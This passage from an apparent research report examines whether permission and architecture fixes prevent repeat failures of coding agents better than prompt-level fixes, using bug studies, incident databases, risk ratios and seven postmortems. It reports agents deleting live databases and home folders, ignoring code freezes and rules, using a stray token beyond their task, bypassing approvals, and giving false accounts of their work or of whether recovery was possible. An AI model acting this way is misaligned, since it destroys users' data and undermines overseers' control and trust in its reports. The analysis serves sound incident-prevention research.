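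| Total | 255 | 62 | 39 | 116 | 38 |

Developers changed the harness for 24% of the bugs and attributed 15% to the model. For most of the others, they discussed the bug without deciding where the fix belonged.

Developers responded differently to different kinds of failure. They changed the harness in 35% of cases where a model gave a tool unexpected values, which software can often check before running the tool. When the model ignored instructions, they changed the harness in 16% of cases and attributed the problem to the model in 33%. In one of these cases, Codex overwrote a user's edits to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying a change. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

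Comparisons of repeat rates could mislead if developers change the harness mainly for faults that software can check, while waiting for better models to fix failures to follow instructions. Harness changes may then have fewer repeat failures simply because they address easier problems.

A harness change can also belong to almost any control layer. One change to LangChain added a prompt reminder about how the model should format its output, which is a text-level fix even though it changed the harness code. A change to Gemini CLI made the software reject any file-read request that did not specify a path, which works whatever the model does. "Attributed to the model" means that a developer blamed the model in a comment, not that anyone retrained it.

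The 24% is probably too high for bug reports in general, because Chen, Chen and colleagues kept only reports that had attracted discussion or a proposed code change. For LangChain and CrewAI, they required a proposed change.

Vendors can also answer a report with documentation alone, for example by warning users not to open untrusted projects. This would be guidance for people, and it matters especially for security vulnerabilities, which the vendor could patch instead. The coding scheme cannot isolate such answers. A comment that refers the user to the manual would probably count as unclear, while a merged edit to the manual would count as a harness change, because the researchers treated every merged change that way. They also did not separate security vulnerabilities from other bugs. The vulnerabilities in the Agent Incident Registry would suit a study of vendors' patches, since a researcher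 could follow each one from its source to the vendor's reply.

### Safety failures without a recorded outcome

Few of those bugs hurt anyone. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) looked specifically for harm during ordinary use of coding tools. It started with 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and three people confirmed 547 of them as safety failures. They rated 326 of the failures (60%) as high or critical in severity, including a session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.

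The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint, which happened in 221 incidents (40%). Destructive operations occurred in 134 incidents, bypassing of access controls or approvals in 100, and false claims about completed work in 86. One incident could fall into several of these categories.

The 221 incidents count against text-level fixes because in each one somebody had already given the instruction. One developer told Claude Code not to modify any existing code, only to add to it. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Enforced controls failed too. In one of the 100 bypasses, an agent used a relative file path to leave the directory it was supposed to stay in. These counts don't show that permissions are twice as reliable as instructions, because nobody counted how often either one held, and users presumably write many more instructions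 than access rules.

Al Hasan and Biswas describe fields for severity, damage, the user's intention, the agent's behaviour and the contributing factors, but none for how the vendor closed an issue or what it changed. They also removed issues that maintainers had marked as duplicates. This avoids counting one event twice, but a "duplicate" may be a report from a second user who met the same failure after a supposed fix, and a study of recurrence would need to keep such reports.

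Researchers could add some of the missing information. GitHub stores a reason when an issue closes, and *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes keeping only reports marked "completed" and then matching those bugs to code changes. But the label does not identify the control layer where a fix was applied, and retraining a model may leave no trace in a public repository.

Among the 547 incidents, reports of agents that lost track of earlier constraints or of the state of their work peaked at 22 in September 2025 and then fell every month, to 5 in January 2026. The total number of reported failures varied from month to month, but the share of this type also fell, from about 16% in October to 4% in December. Al Hasan and Biswas think newer models that can handle longer texts may be the reason, but they cannot confirm it because many reports do not state which model the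 user had.

### Repeats in one agent runtime

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows fixes over time in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses several language models, and sends digests and replies through WhatsApp and Discord. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong but every automated check reported success. Only four involved made-up content. Most of the others were ordinary software and operating faults, such as a backup that the computer's security settings blocked.

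Wu's protocol requires an analysis before any fix. The analysis must trace the causes from the first event to what the user saw, and distinguish the trigger that started the failure, the design flaw that spread it and the gap that hid it. It must also reconstruct the timeline, explain why the failure happened when it did, and propose new rules or checks. Wu did this work with Claude, which also helped write the postmortems and the paper. No independent coder reviewed the classification.

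The fixes changed quite different things, as five of the cases show.

| Failure | Fix | Control layer |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages got into a job's input, and a model wrote them up as an industry crisis | Keep error messages out of the input, clean up text encoding, add warnings to the prompt | Architecture, plus instructions to the model |
| A system alert in the chat history led a model to give irrelevant repair instructions | Remove alerts before the model receives the history | Architecture |
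| A model announced a software release that had not happened | Label sources and ban the invented phrase in the prompt | Instructions to the model |
| The agent wrote notes in a file that also controlled its replies, and users got no answers for 13 hours | Intercept the agent's attempts to write to such files | Permissions |
| A new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule | Compare the schedule with a master list and correct it automatically | Structural: software replaces a manual step |

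Wu's text-level measures, source labels and prompt warnings, reduced the kinds of unsupported claim they targeted by 53% to 92% in the affected job. These percentages are based on counts of wording patterns, such as conclusions introduced by "therefore", not on counts of statements shown to be false.

Enforced checks did not always work. Wu discovered that 67 of them had been running empty code for months and passing every time, but only after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check and finding that nothing happened. The software that corrected the job schedule also created the same duplicate entry three times, until Wu stopped it from making changes during audits.

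Wu sorts lessons by whether they ended with a repair in one place, became a written rule, or became a scanner, a program that searches all the code for the same fault. Every repeat followed a repair in one place. In one case, Wu restored a missing line that loads a software library, and two days later an automated tool left the same line out of eight other scripts. No lesson that had become a scanner had a recorded repeat by the end of the study.

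This compares narrow fixes with broad ones, so it does not support structural fixes in particular. The repair that failed in eight other scripts was a change to code, not to a policy or prompt. If every repeat followed a repair in one place, then lessons that led only to a written rule had no recorded repeats either, so the record does not show that scanners worked better than rules.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them, but that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 (87%). The 87% is a judgement about future failures, not a count of repeats that the checks stopped. The study covered about eight weeks of incidents, which left little time for repeats to appear. The longest failure went unresolved for 60 days, so a repeat of that kind could have been under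 way when Wu stopped counting.

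## How to tell whether a fix prevented a repeat

Wu could count repeats because one person ran the system, made every fix and wrote down what happened afterwards. To test whether structural fixes predict fewer repeats than text-level ones, researchers would need the same history for many systems: the layer where each fix was made, how much people used the system afterwards, and whether it failed again in the same way.

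Where a fix is applied can predict whether a failure will repeat, even if the fix doesn't prevent the repeat. For example, companies that narrow an agent's permissions may also test more carefully, so their systems might have failed less often after any fix. An insurer could still use the pattern to decide which customers are risky, but an engineer choosing between a new prompt and a new permission needs to know what the fix itself does.

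### What counts as a repeat

Suppose the invented company whose agent deleted a table of customer records responds by restricting the agent's login. The table below shows how three definitions of a repeat would apply to invented events over the next year.

| Later event | Same system | Same product, any user | Same mechanism anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's agent deletes another table through a forgotten second login | 1 | 1 | 1 |
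| Two other customers of the same agent product lose tables | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents from three other vendors delete tables they took for test data | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Repeats | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The right definition of a repeat depends on which systems the fix could affect. The restricted login protects one installation, so only the first event is evidence of whether it worked. If the vendor had narrowed the product's default permissions, the two other customers' losses would count as well. The other vendors' failures don't show whether either fix worked, though they are relevant to whether the industry learns from accidents.

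There is no agreed rule for telling whether a fix prevented a repeat. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsolved questions: whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across separate deployments. A database that merged all the deletions above into one incident would show no recurrence.

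The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a "variant" as a distinct event involving the same system, with similar causes and harms. A later article or lawsuit about the original event counts only as another report. A variant can be the same installation failing again or the same product failing at another user, so the label does not distinguish between these two kinds of repeat. Editors may also open a new incident instead of a variant when merging the events would hide different people or places, so counting only variants would miss some repeats.

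Counting articles rather than individual cases would inflate the number of repeats, just as it inflates counts of fixes. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

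"The same mechanism" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes eight ordinary software incidents that a team debugged with AI agents over ten days. Six of them arose in the part of the system that handles locks and keeps transactions consistent. Those six count as one failure and five repeats if the mechanism is "a fault in that part", but they may be six different failures if it is the exact root cause. *AIR* (2026), a study of automated incident response for agents, uses a narrow definition and counts a success when a new rule prevents the same incident in future runs. A narrow definition favours narrow fixes, such as a prompt that protects one table by name, so researchers should choose the definition before looking at the outcomes.

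If the restricted login blocks a second deletion, the agent has repeated its mistake without causing harm. This is not a repeat incident, because an incident requires harm, but it is the best available evidence that the fix was needed and worked. The AI Incident Database will rarely contain such evidence, because its guide usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stopped.

### Risk ratio and rate ratio

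Epidemiologists compare two groups with ratios that carry over directly to fixes. The risk ratio divides the share of text-level fixes followed by a repeat by the same share for structural fixes. The rate ratio divides repeats per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use during which a repeat could have occurred and been noticed:

risk ratio = (repeats ÷ fixes, text-level) / (repeats ÷ fixes, structural)

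rate ratio = (repeats ÷ exposure, text-level) / (repeats ÷ exposure, structural)

A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means more repeats after text-level fixes. The following numbers are invented, and each fix has at most one repeat.

| | Text-level | Structural | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 60 | 40 | |
| Repeats | 18 | 6 | |
| Share with a repeat | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Average time watched | 12 months | 6 months | |
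| Total exposure | 720 system-months | 240 system-months | |
| Repeats per system-month | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1.0 |

The risk ratio of 2.0 suggests that text-level fixes fail twice as often, but with only 24 repeats, chance alone could produce a gap this large. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/18 − 1/60 + 1/6 − 1/40), or about 0.42, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.6. This interval includes 1, the ratio at which both kinds of fix fail equally often.

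The bigger problem is that the researcher watched the text-level group for twice as long, so those systems had twice the time to fail again. Adjusting for this removes the difference. But the equal rates do not show that the fixes work equally well, because the rate ratio has an interval of about 0.4 to 2.5, which is consistent with a large advantage for either group.

When both groups have similar follow-up, the risk ratio and the rate ratio are usually close. In a teaching example from *ERIC Notebook* (2015), an epidemiology series from the University of North Carolina, 60 of 200 people in one group fall ill and 25 of 200 in the other, so the risk ratio is 2.4. The groups have 175 and 188 person-years of follow-up, respectively, so the rate ratio is 2.6.

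To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repeat rates of 30% and 15%, a study would need about 120 fixes in each group, even with equal follow-up. The total of about 240 is far more than the 87 harmful incidents without an attacker that Kumar and colleagues found.

Months are also a crude measure of exposure, because one agent may run a thousand sessions a day while another runs one a week. For the deleted table, counting sessions with database access would be better, and counting attempted deletions better still. Mengesha and colleagues suggest making such choices explicit by asking how many harmful events occur per period among some group with an opportunity for harm. For fixes, one might ask, "Among agents with live database access whose operators narrowed their permissions after a wrongful deletion, how many delete customer data again per thousand sessions?"

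Counting failures without accounting for use can make a system look worse even when its failure rate is falling. For their own case, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60% to about a third, although the number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

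These are rough estimates. The estimated improvement comes entirely from percentages that OpenAI published for its own models, measured on deliberately difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Their model gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The rest was too uncertain to classify.

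### Why the groups may not be comparable

A comparison can be unfair even when its exposure figures are correct. In the Agent Incident Registry, 8% of the records about generative agents that needed approval for important actions involved real harm, against 54% for fully autonomous ones. Of the 25 approval records, 23 came from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability reports, which hardly ever involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of record types, using the whole registry, the shares involving real harm were 41% and 45%. Even those figures depend on a handful of approval cases from real use, so we cannot tell from them whether approval helps.

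Comparisons between fixes can also be biased, because companies choose a fix to suit the incident. A company that has lost live customer data is more likely to rebuild its permissions than one whose chatbot was rude. Systems that can do severe damage tend to have broad access, and if they are also heavily used, another failure is more likely whatever the fix. This makes structural fixes look less effective than they are. They would look more effective than they are if companies used them mainly for easier faults, as the bug reports for coding agents suggested. Comparing only incidents of similar severity and type would reduce both biases, but would leave fewer incidents in each group.

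Teams often apply several fixes at once. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* describes a team that put two to four new versions into production on every incident day. If any change in a bundle is structural, the coding rule classes the whole bundle as structural. This makes structural fixes look more effective, because the group's results include the effects of any new prompts or staff training in the same bundle. A researcher could analyse bundles separately if enough incidents with only one kind of fix remained.

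Withdrawn systems also make the structural group look better than it is, because they count as architecture fixes and cannot fail again. Suppose that 10 of the 40 structural fixes in the worked example were complete shutdowns. Without them, 6 of the remaining 30 systems had a repeat, or 20%, and the risk ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5. A rate ratio avoids the problem if the researcher stops counting exposure on the day of the shutdown. A shutdown does prevent repeats, but it also ends the service, so it doesn't show how well a permission protects a system that is still running.

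Models also improve while researchers wait for repeats. In the self-harm estimates, the share of bad responses from ChatGPT's default model was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A company that had rewritten its system prompt in July would have seen far fewer failures by December even if the new prompt did nothing. This makes every fix look more effective than it is. Structural fixes benefit most if companies try a prompt first and change permissions after a second failure, because the permissions are then changed on a newer model. Comparing fixes made in the same months on the same model would reduce the bias. The brand name is not enough to identify the model, because a product can change substantially while keeping its name, as Atherton and McGregor warn.

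An announced fix may never happen. If a company promises an approval step and does not build it, the next incident is wrongly counted as a failure of approval steps. Some companies also make structural changes without announcing them, and a researcher who sees only the new policy will credit the policy with the result. Both errors tend to make structural fixes and other fixes look more alike than they are. Promised fixes probably go unbuilt more often when they are structural, because building them takes longer than editing a prompt, so studies may underestimate how well structural fixes work.

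Reporting bias can skew the result in either direction. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent prominent companies, and a repeat at a famous firm is more likely to reach the news than one at a small supplier. If large firms choose structural fixes more often, those fixes will seem to fail more often. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable reporting bias cancels out when researchers compare one period with the next. But the bias may change after an incident, because journalists and users start looking for the same failure, which would make all fixes look worse.

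Controlled replications avoid most of these problems by giving identical agents different fixes. A researcher using field data has to correct for each problem separately, which is possible only if someone recorded the necessary facts.

### What a usable record contains

Ezell and colleagues say that to find the cause of an agent incident, investigators need activity logs, the exact model and system version, change logs, and details of the agent's tools and how it got access to them. One of their cases is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers demonstrated that a malicious email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories do not contain enough information to judge whether the patch was adequate. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the logs,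 the model's reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences and the patch to judge that.

Their list is designed for explaining one incident, and a study of recurrence needs some further fields. The table combines the two.

| Field | Why a recurrence study needs it | On the list of Ezell and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Product, installation and failure mechanism | To decide which later failures are repeats | Partly |
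| Model and software versions, before and after | To separate the fix from a model update | Yes |
| The exact change to prompts, filters, tools or access | To assign the fix to a control layer | Mostly, in change logs |
| Dates when the fix took effect and when anyone weakened or removed it | To start and stop counting exposure | Partly, in change logs |
| Evidence that the fix was in force | To exclude fixes that were only announced | Partly, in logs |
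| Severity, and the agent's access at the time | To compare similar incidents | Access only |
| Sessions or actions after the fix | To calculate a rate | Not directly; complete logs would show it |
| Later failures and blocked attempts | To count repeats and show the fix at work | No |
| Date and reason that observation ended | To handle withdrawn systems | No |

Current databases lack most of these fields, but newer reporting schemes would supply some of them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a time-stamped record of model updates, changes to safety layers and changes to tool access, and their reporting template links initial, follow-up and final reports by a shared number. They also note that the "end date" in the European Commission's reporting template could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template defines it as the day the system returned to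 normal functioning. After a rollback, that may be weeks before anyone repairs the fault, and counting exposure from that date would treat failures that happened before the fix existed as failures of the fix.

Logs may also be deleted too soon. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If an agent deletes a second table six months after the first, the logs of the first deletion may be gone, making it impossible to check whether the mechanism was the same. Ezell and colleagues recommend extending retention when an incident needs more investigation. To identify repeats, the extension would have to cover the whole follow-up period.

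### Matching old incidents to new systems

Researchers also need a way to recognise repeats among thousands of records. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that compares the title and text of a new report with existing incidents in the AI Incident Database and ranks the likely matches, a job that editors had done by hand. This would help prevent ten articles about one event from being recorded as ten incidents, but it could also hide real repeats. Reports of two deletions by the same agent, three months apart, may read almost identically, and an editor who accepts the top match could file the second as another report on the first.

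The AI Incident Database has also described a way to connect past incidents with systems that companies run today, in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026). The method comes from Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. It matches incidents by use case rather than by vendor or model name, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, and a relevant incident may involve a different model.

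A language model writes a short statement of what the system in each incident was for, worded as if written before the system went into use. It writes a similar statement for each entry in a company's list of AI systems. The software converts the statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for pairs that are close together. A company planning to use a coding assistant could then learn about an incident in which a different assistant produced unlicensed code.

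Matching systems by purpose is a sensible way to warn people, but it doesn't show that two failures had the same cause. Two customer-service chatbots would match even if one invented a refund policy and the other leaked an address. A recurrence study could treat the matches as candidates and check by hand whether the failures share a mechanism, but it would still miss failures that never reached the database. Kornilova and colleagues warn that a system with no matching incident may still be risky, and that the machine-written statements can misdescribe a system's purpose.

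## Postmortems of agents that deleted data or broke services

After a few agent accidents, the people involved published enough detail to show who changed what, and at which control layer. This section covers seven cases in which an agent doing ordinary work, with no attacker and no staged test, caused data loss or broke a service. In each case, the user, the agent's vendor or the infrastructure provider publicly acknowledged the incident and described a response.

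These conditions exclude most complaints. In November 2025, for example, a user reported that Google's coding tool Antigravity had deleted a drive partition while clearing a project cache. According to the AI Incident Database, Google said it knew of the report and was investigating. That response doesn't describe a fix, so there is nothing to assign to a layer yet.

An agent's user, its vendor and the infrastructure provider control different things. The user runs the agent and decides which credentials are on the machine. The vendor writes the agent's system prompt, chooses its default settings and builds its sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can reach. The infrastructure provider hosts the servers or the database and decides what happens when a delete request arrives.

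### What the agents had been told

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app at the time, so the agent's experiments were not separated from the real data. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

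The DataTalks.Club accident was closer to a misunderstanding. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the club's course platform, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He manages the platform's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. On February 26, 2026, he used Claude Code to add a second website to the same Terraform setup. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform acted as if nothing existed and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

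He then gave the agent an archive of the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state file, which now included the live platform. The command removed the database, with two and a half years of student work, and all the snapshots Grigorev could see. Amazon Web Services (AWS), his provider, found another snapshot and restored it 24 hours later. Claude had advised him at the start to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

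PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, had more text in place than either of them. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On April 24, 2026, the company's coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a credential problem in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent found an access token for managing web domains, which Crane had stored in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database in one request. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

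Crane says both Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules were in force. He quotes the agent's later explanation, which listed the rules it had broken, and calls it a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Lemkin's agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback would work.

The explanation is more useful for the wording of one rule, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt. The rule prohibits destructive or irreversible *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's literal wording didn't cover a delete request to a hosting company, though a sensible reader would have applied it anyway.

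Only in the code freeze case did an agent clearly break a plain instruction. Grigorev's agent was instructed correctly but had the wrong list. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Stronger wording might have made it check first, but it had misidentified live data, as the hypothetical agent did when it mistook customer records for test data.

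Agents can also ignore warnings from software. Prisma, which makes database tools, says agents often bypass its warnings, partly because the error message names the option that skips the check. In its example, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at the live database. If an agent can confirm its own request, this kind of confirmation step works as an instruction rather than a permission.

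### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, later reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to the summary of that story in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro decided by itself to "delete and re-create the environment". One source said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

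Amazon rejected this account in a public statement, blaming "misconfigured access controls", specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

A smaller dispute concerns a second incident. Amazon said in a public statement that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false, but it also told reporters that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something failed outside AWS, in which case Amazon is disputing only where the incident happened.

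The two diagnoses of the December outage can both be partly right. If Kiro did delete the environment, the outage required both the agent's choice to delete it and a role that allowed the deletion, and changing either would have prevented it. The dispute over which was "the" cause still matters because it determines who has to fix something.

If the agent's choice was the cause, Amazon should act as Kiro's vendor and change the model, its instructions or its default approvals, which would benefit every Kiro customer. If the role was the cause, Amazon only has to tighten its own access rules, as any Kiro user could, but that would not help an outside customer with an equally broad role. Amazon tightened its own rules, and it says it added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Its statement mentions no change to Kiro.

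Peer review is a reasonable fix under either diagnosis, since a colleague can stop a bad deletion whoever proposed it. Amazon does not say whether software enforces the review, so the fix could be a permission or only guidance for people.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The company's internal report might settle the question, but it is not public. The comparison with other tools also ignores how often such mistakes happen. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but may have been much less likely to try. The lack of evidence for a difference is informative only if someone at Amazon has counted how often these mistakes happen with and without Kiro.

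### Controls that were off or missed the route

The other three cases involve coding agents on people's own computers. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reported losing personal documents on August 13, 2025, when a command deleted the home folder during troubleshooting. Cursor's staff did not establish the cause, which makes this the weakest case of the seven. They recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, restricting it to a list of permitted commands, or turning off Auto-Run, the setting that lets the agent run commands without asking.

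In spring 2026, Windows users of Cursor began to report larger losses. In the thread *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, online by the end of May, a user had asked the agent to delete one copied code repository and lost a OneDrive folder and most of a disk. A Cursor employee replied that the company knew about this type of bug. When one Windows command program passes a delete command to another, the quotation marks around a folder's path can be misread, so the command applies to the whole drive.

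OpenAI confirmed a similar problem in its coding agent, Codex. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who investigated a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Most commonly, the model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the variable that stores the home folder's location, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. The users had usually turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review.

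In six of the seven cases (all except Replit), a control that might have stopped the deletion or made it reversible already existed, but it was off, badly configured or did not cover the route the agent took. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. Cursor had a protection for files outside the project, but staff explained in *Critical incident* that it covered only the agent's editing tools, not terminal commands. AWS offered deletion protection, but Grigorev enabled it only afterwards.

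A permission that the user must switch on complicates a simple comparison of layers, because it depends on people in much the same way as a policy does. Users also have decent reasons to leave it off. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive*, a user who had lost a drive was advised to approve every command and replied that this would make Auto-Run meaningless. The user had asked only for a copy of a repository and saw no reason to prepare for deletions.

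### Who changed what

In the table, "announced" means a party promised a change or had started on it. "Confirmed" means the party, its documentation or a description of the released version presents the change as done. In most cases, no outsider has tested the change.

The table omits separate backups because they help after a deletion but do not prevent one. Railway's 48-hour delay counts as an architecture fix because it removes the ability to destroy a volume immediately. Classing the delay as recovery would reduce the number of structural fixes by one.

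| Case | Text already in place | What failed | Fix by the user | Fix by the agent's vendor | Fix by the infrastructure provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Code freeze | The agent could change the live database | None reported | Separate databases: architecture, confirmed. Planning-only mode: permissions if enforced, announced | Replit is also the provider |
| Cursor, August 2025 | None reported | A command deleted the home folder | None reported | Advice on settings: guidance for people, confirmed | Not involved |
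| Kiro, December 2025 | None reported | A role had too much access, according to Amazon | Peer review: permissions if enforced, confirmed by Amazon | None reported | None reported |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Instruction to delete only duplicates | An old state file listed the live system | Agent barred from running commands, deletion protection: permissions, confirmed. Shared state file: architecture, confirmed | None reported | None reported |
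| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor's system prompt and project rules | A broad token allowed immediate deletion | None reported | None reported | Delayed deletion: architecture, confirmed. Clearer choice of token: announced |
| Cursor on Windows, spring 2026 | Request to delete one folder | A misread path, with no sandbox | None reported | Advice on settings: guidance for people, confirmed. More careful models: model changes, announced | Not involved |
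| Codex, July 2026 | None reported | The agent deleted the wrong folder, usually with the sandbox off | None reported | More delete commands blocked: permissions, confirmed | Not involved |

Four of the seven cases led to a confirmed structural fix, and the Kiro case would be a fifth if software enforces the peer review. Both Cursor cases led to advice. Nobody reported rewriting a prompt as the remedy, but some vendors may have done so, since they can edit a system prompt without announcing it.

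No case had fixes reported by two independent parties. Users made the known changes in two cases, agent vendors in four, and a separate infrastructure provider in one. Crane published his account about a day after the deletion, while he was still reconstructing bookings, so PocketOS may well have changed its setup later. He directed most of his demands at Railway: confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the data.

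Each fix protects only the systems its maker controls. Grigorev's changes protect one course platform, but not other users of Claude Code. Railway's delay protects all its customers, whichever agent they use, but a company that hosts its database elsewhere is no safer. A change in Cursor would have reached Cursor users at every hosting company, but neither Crane nor Railway describes one.

Railway was able to change its API quickly because it could extend the deletion delay its dashboard already had. Abdelwahab announced the change in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirmed it on May 1, a week after the accident. Railway also recovered the lost data and began delaying the deletion of backups.

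Abdelwahab wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is too strong. An agent with a broad token can still delete a volume, and the service would presumably be down until somebody restored the volume. The delay also applies only to deleting volumes, so it would not help if an agent logged in to a database and deleted the rows.

The token would be the better place for a fix that prevents the deletion itself. Crane describes every Railway token as having full power, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one that works only within a single project or environment. Crane's token covered his whole account because the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would probably have blocked the deletion. But these limits mainly control where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could only manage domains. Railway has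 promised only to reconsider how users choose between token types.

OpenAI's fix also extended an existing control. Codex blocks a list of destructive command patterns regardless of the user's approval settings. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that a version released on July 16, two days after the first reports of deletions, added more forms of the delete command to the list. This fix counts as structural, but it is a deny-list, the type of control that proved fragile in the tests Rashidi reviewed.

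Replit had to build more. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on July 20, 2025 that development and live databases would be separated, and the separation was in beta four days later, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's documentation in December 2026, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads from a copy. The agent can still delete a column in the development database, and that change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval before publishing, so the protection then depends on the user reading the warning.

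The separation also did not reach every app at once. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026. A count of repeat failures starting from the July 2025 announcement would therefore include nearly eleven months in which some apps lacked the fix.

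The table would have been different if it had relied on press coverage alone. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says that none of Grigorev's preventive measures changed the agent he was using. In his postmortem, Grigorev says he disabled all the agent's permissions, including writing files, and now runs every Terraform command himself. Someone coding the incident from the article would have recorded the deletion protection but missed the restriction on the agent. Grigorev was only considering a separate AWS account for the new site, but a careless reader could also record that as an architecture fix already in place.

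### Later failures in the same products

Cursor on Windows is the clearest example of a failure repeating after a text-level fix. In the thread from May, an employee advised users to keep Auto-Run off for destructive commands and to work in a dedicated folder, but could not say when the bug would be fixed. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive*, which was online by late July, another user lost most of a drive when the agent tried to clear a build folder. Staff identified the same misread path and gave much the same advice. They confirmed that Windows commands still had no sandbox and said that approving commands would not fully remove the risk. An undated thread, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, describes the agent running the same kind of command after a user typed only "sync".

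These incidents are repeats in the same product, and Cursor's staff connected them. The advice didn't stop the failure from reaching other users. It's unknown how often the advice failed, because nobody has published how many Windows users saw it, how many followed it, or how many sessions they ran.

Cursor could provide a much better comparison, because its agent has a sandbox on macOS but not on Windows, while the product and available models are otherwise similar. If Cursor published destructive deletions per thousand sessions on each system, the difference would be some evidence of the sandbox's effect. The comparison would still be confounded, because the misread path is specific to Windows and would cause extra deletions there even if both systems had the same protection.

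Cursor's enforced controls have failed too. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from acting until the user approves. The agent had deleted files after a user told it not to run anything.

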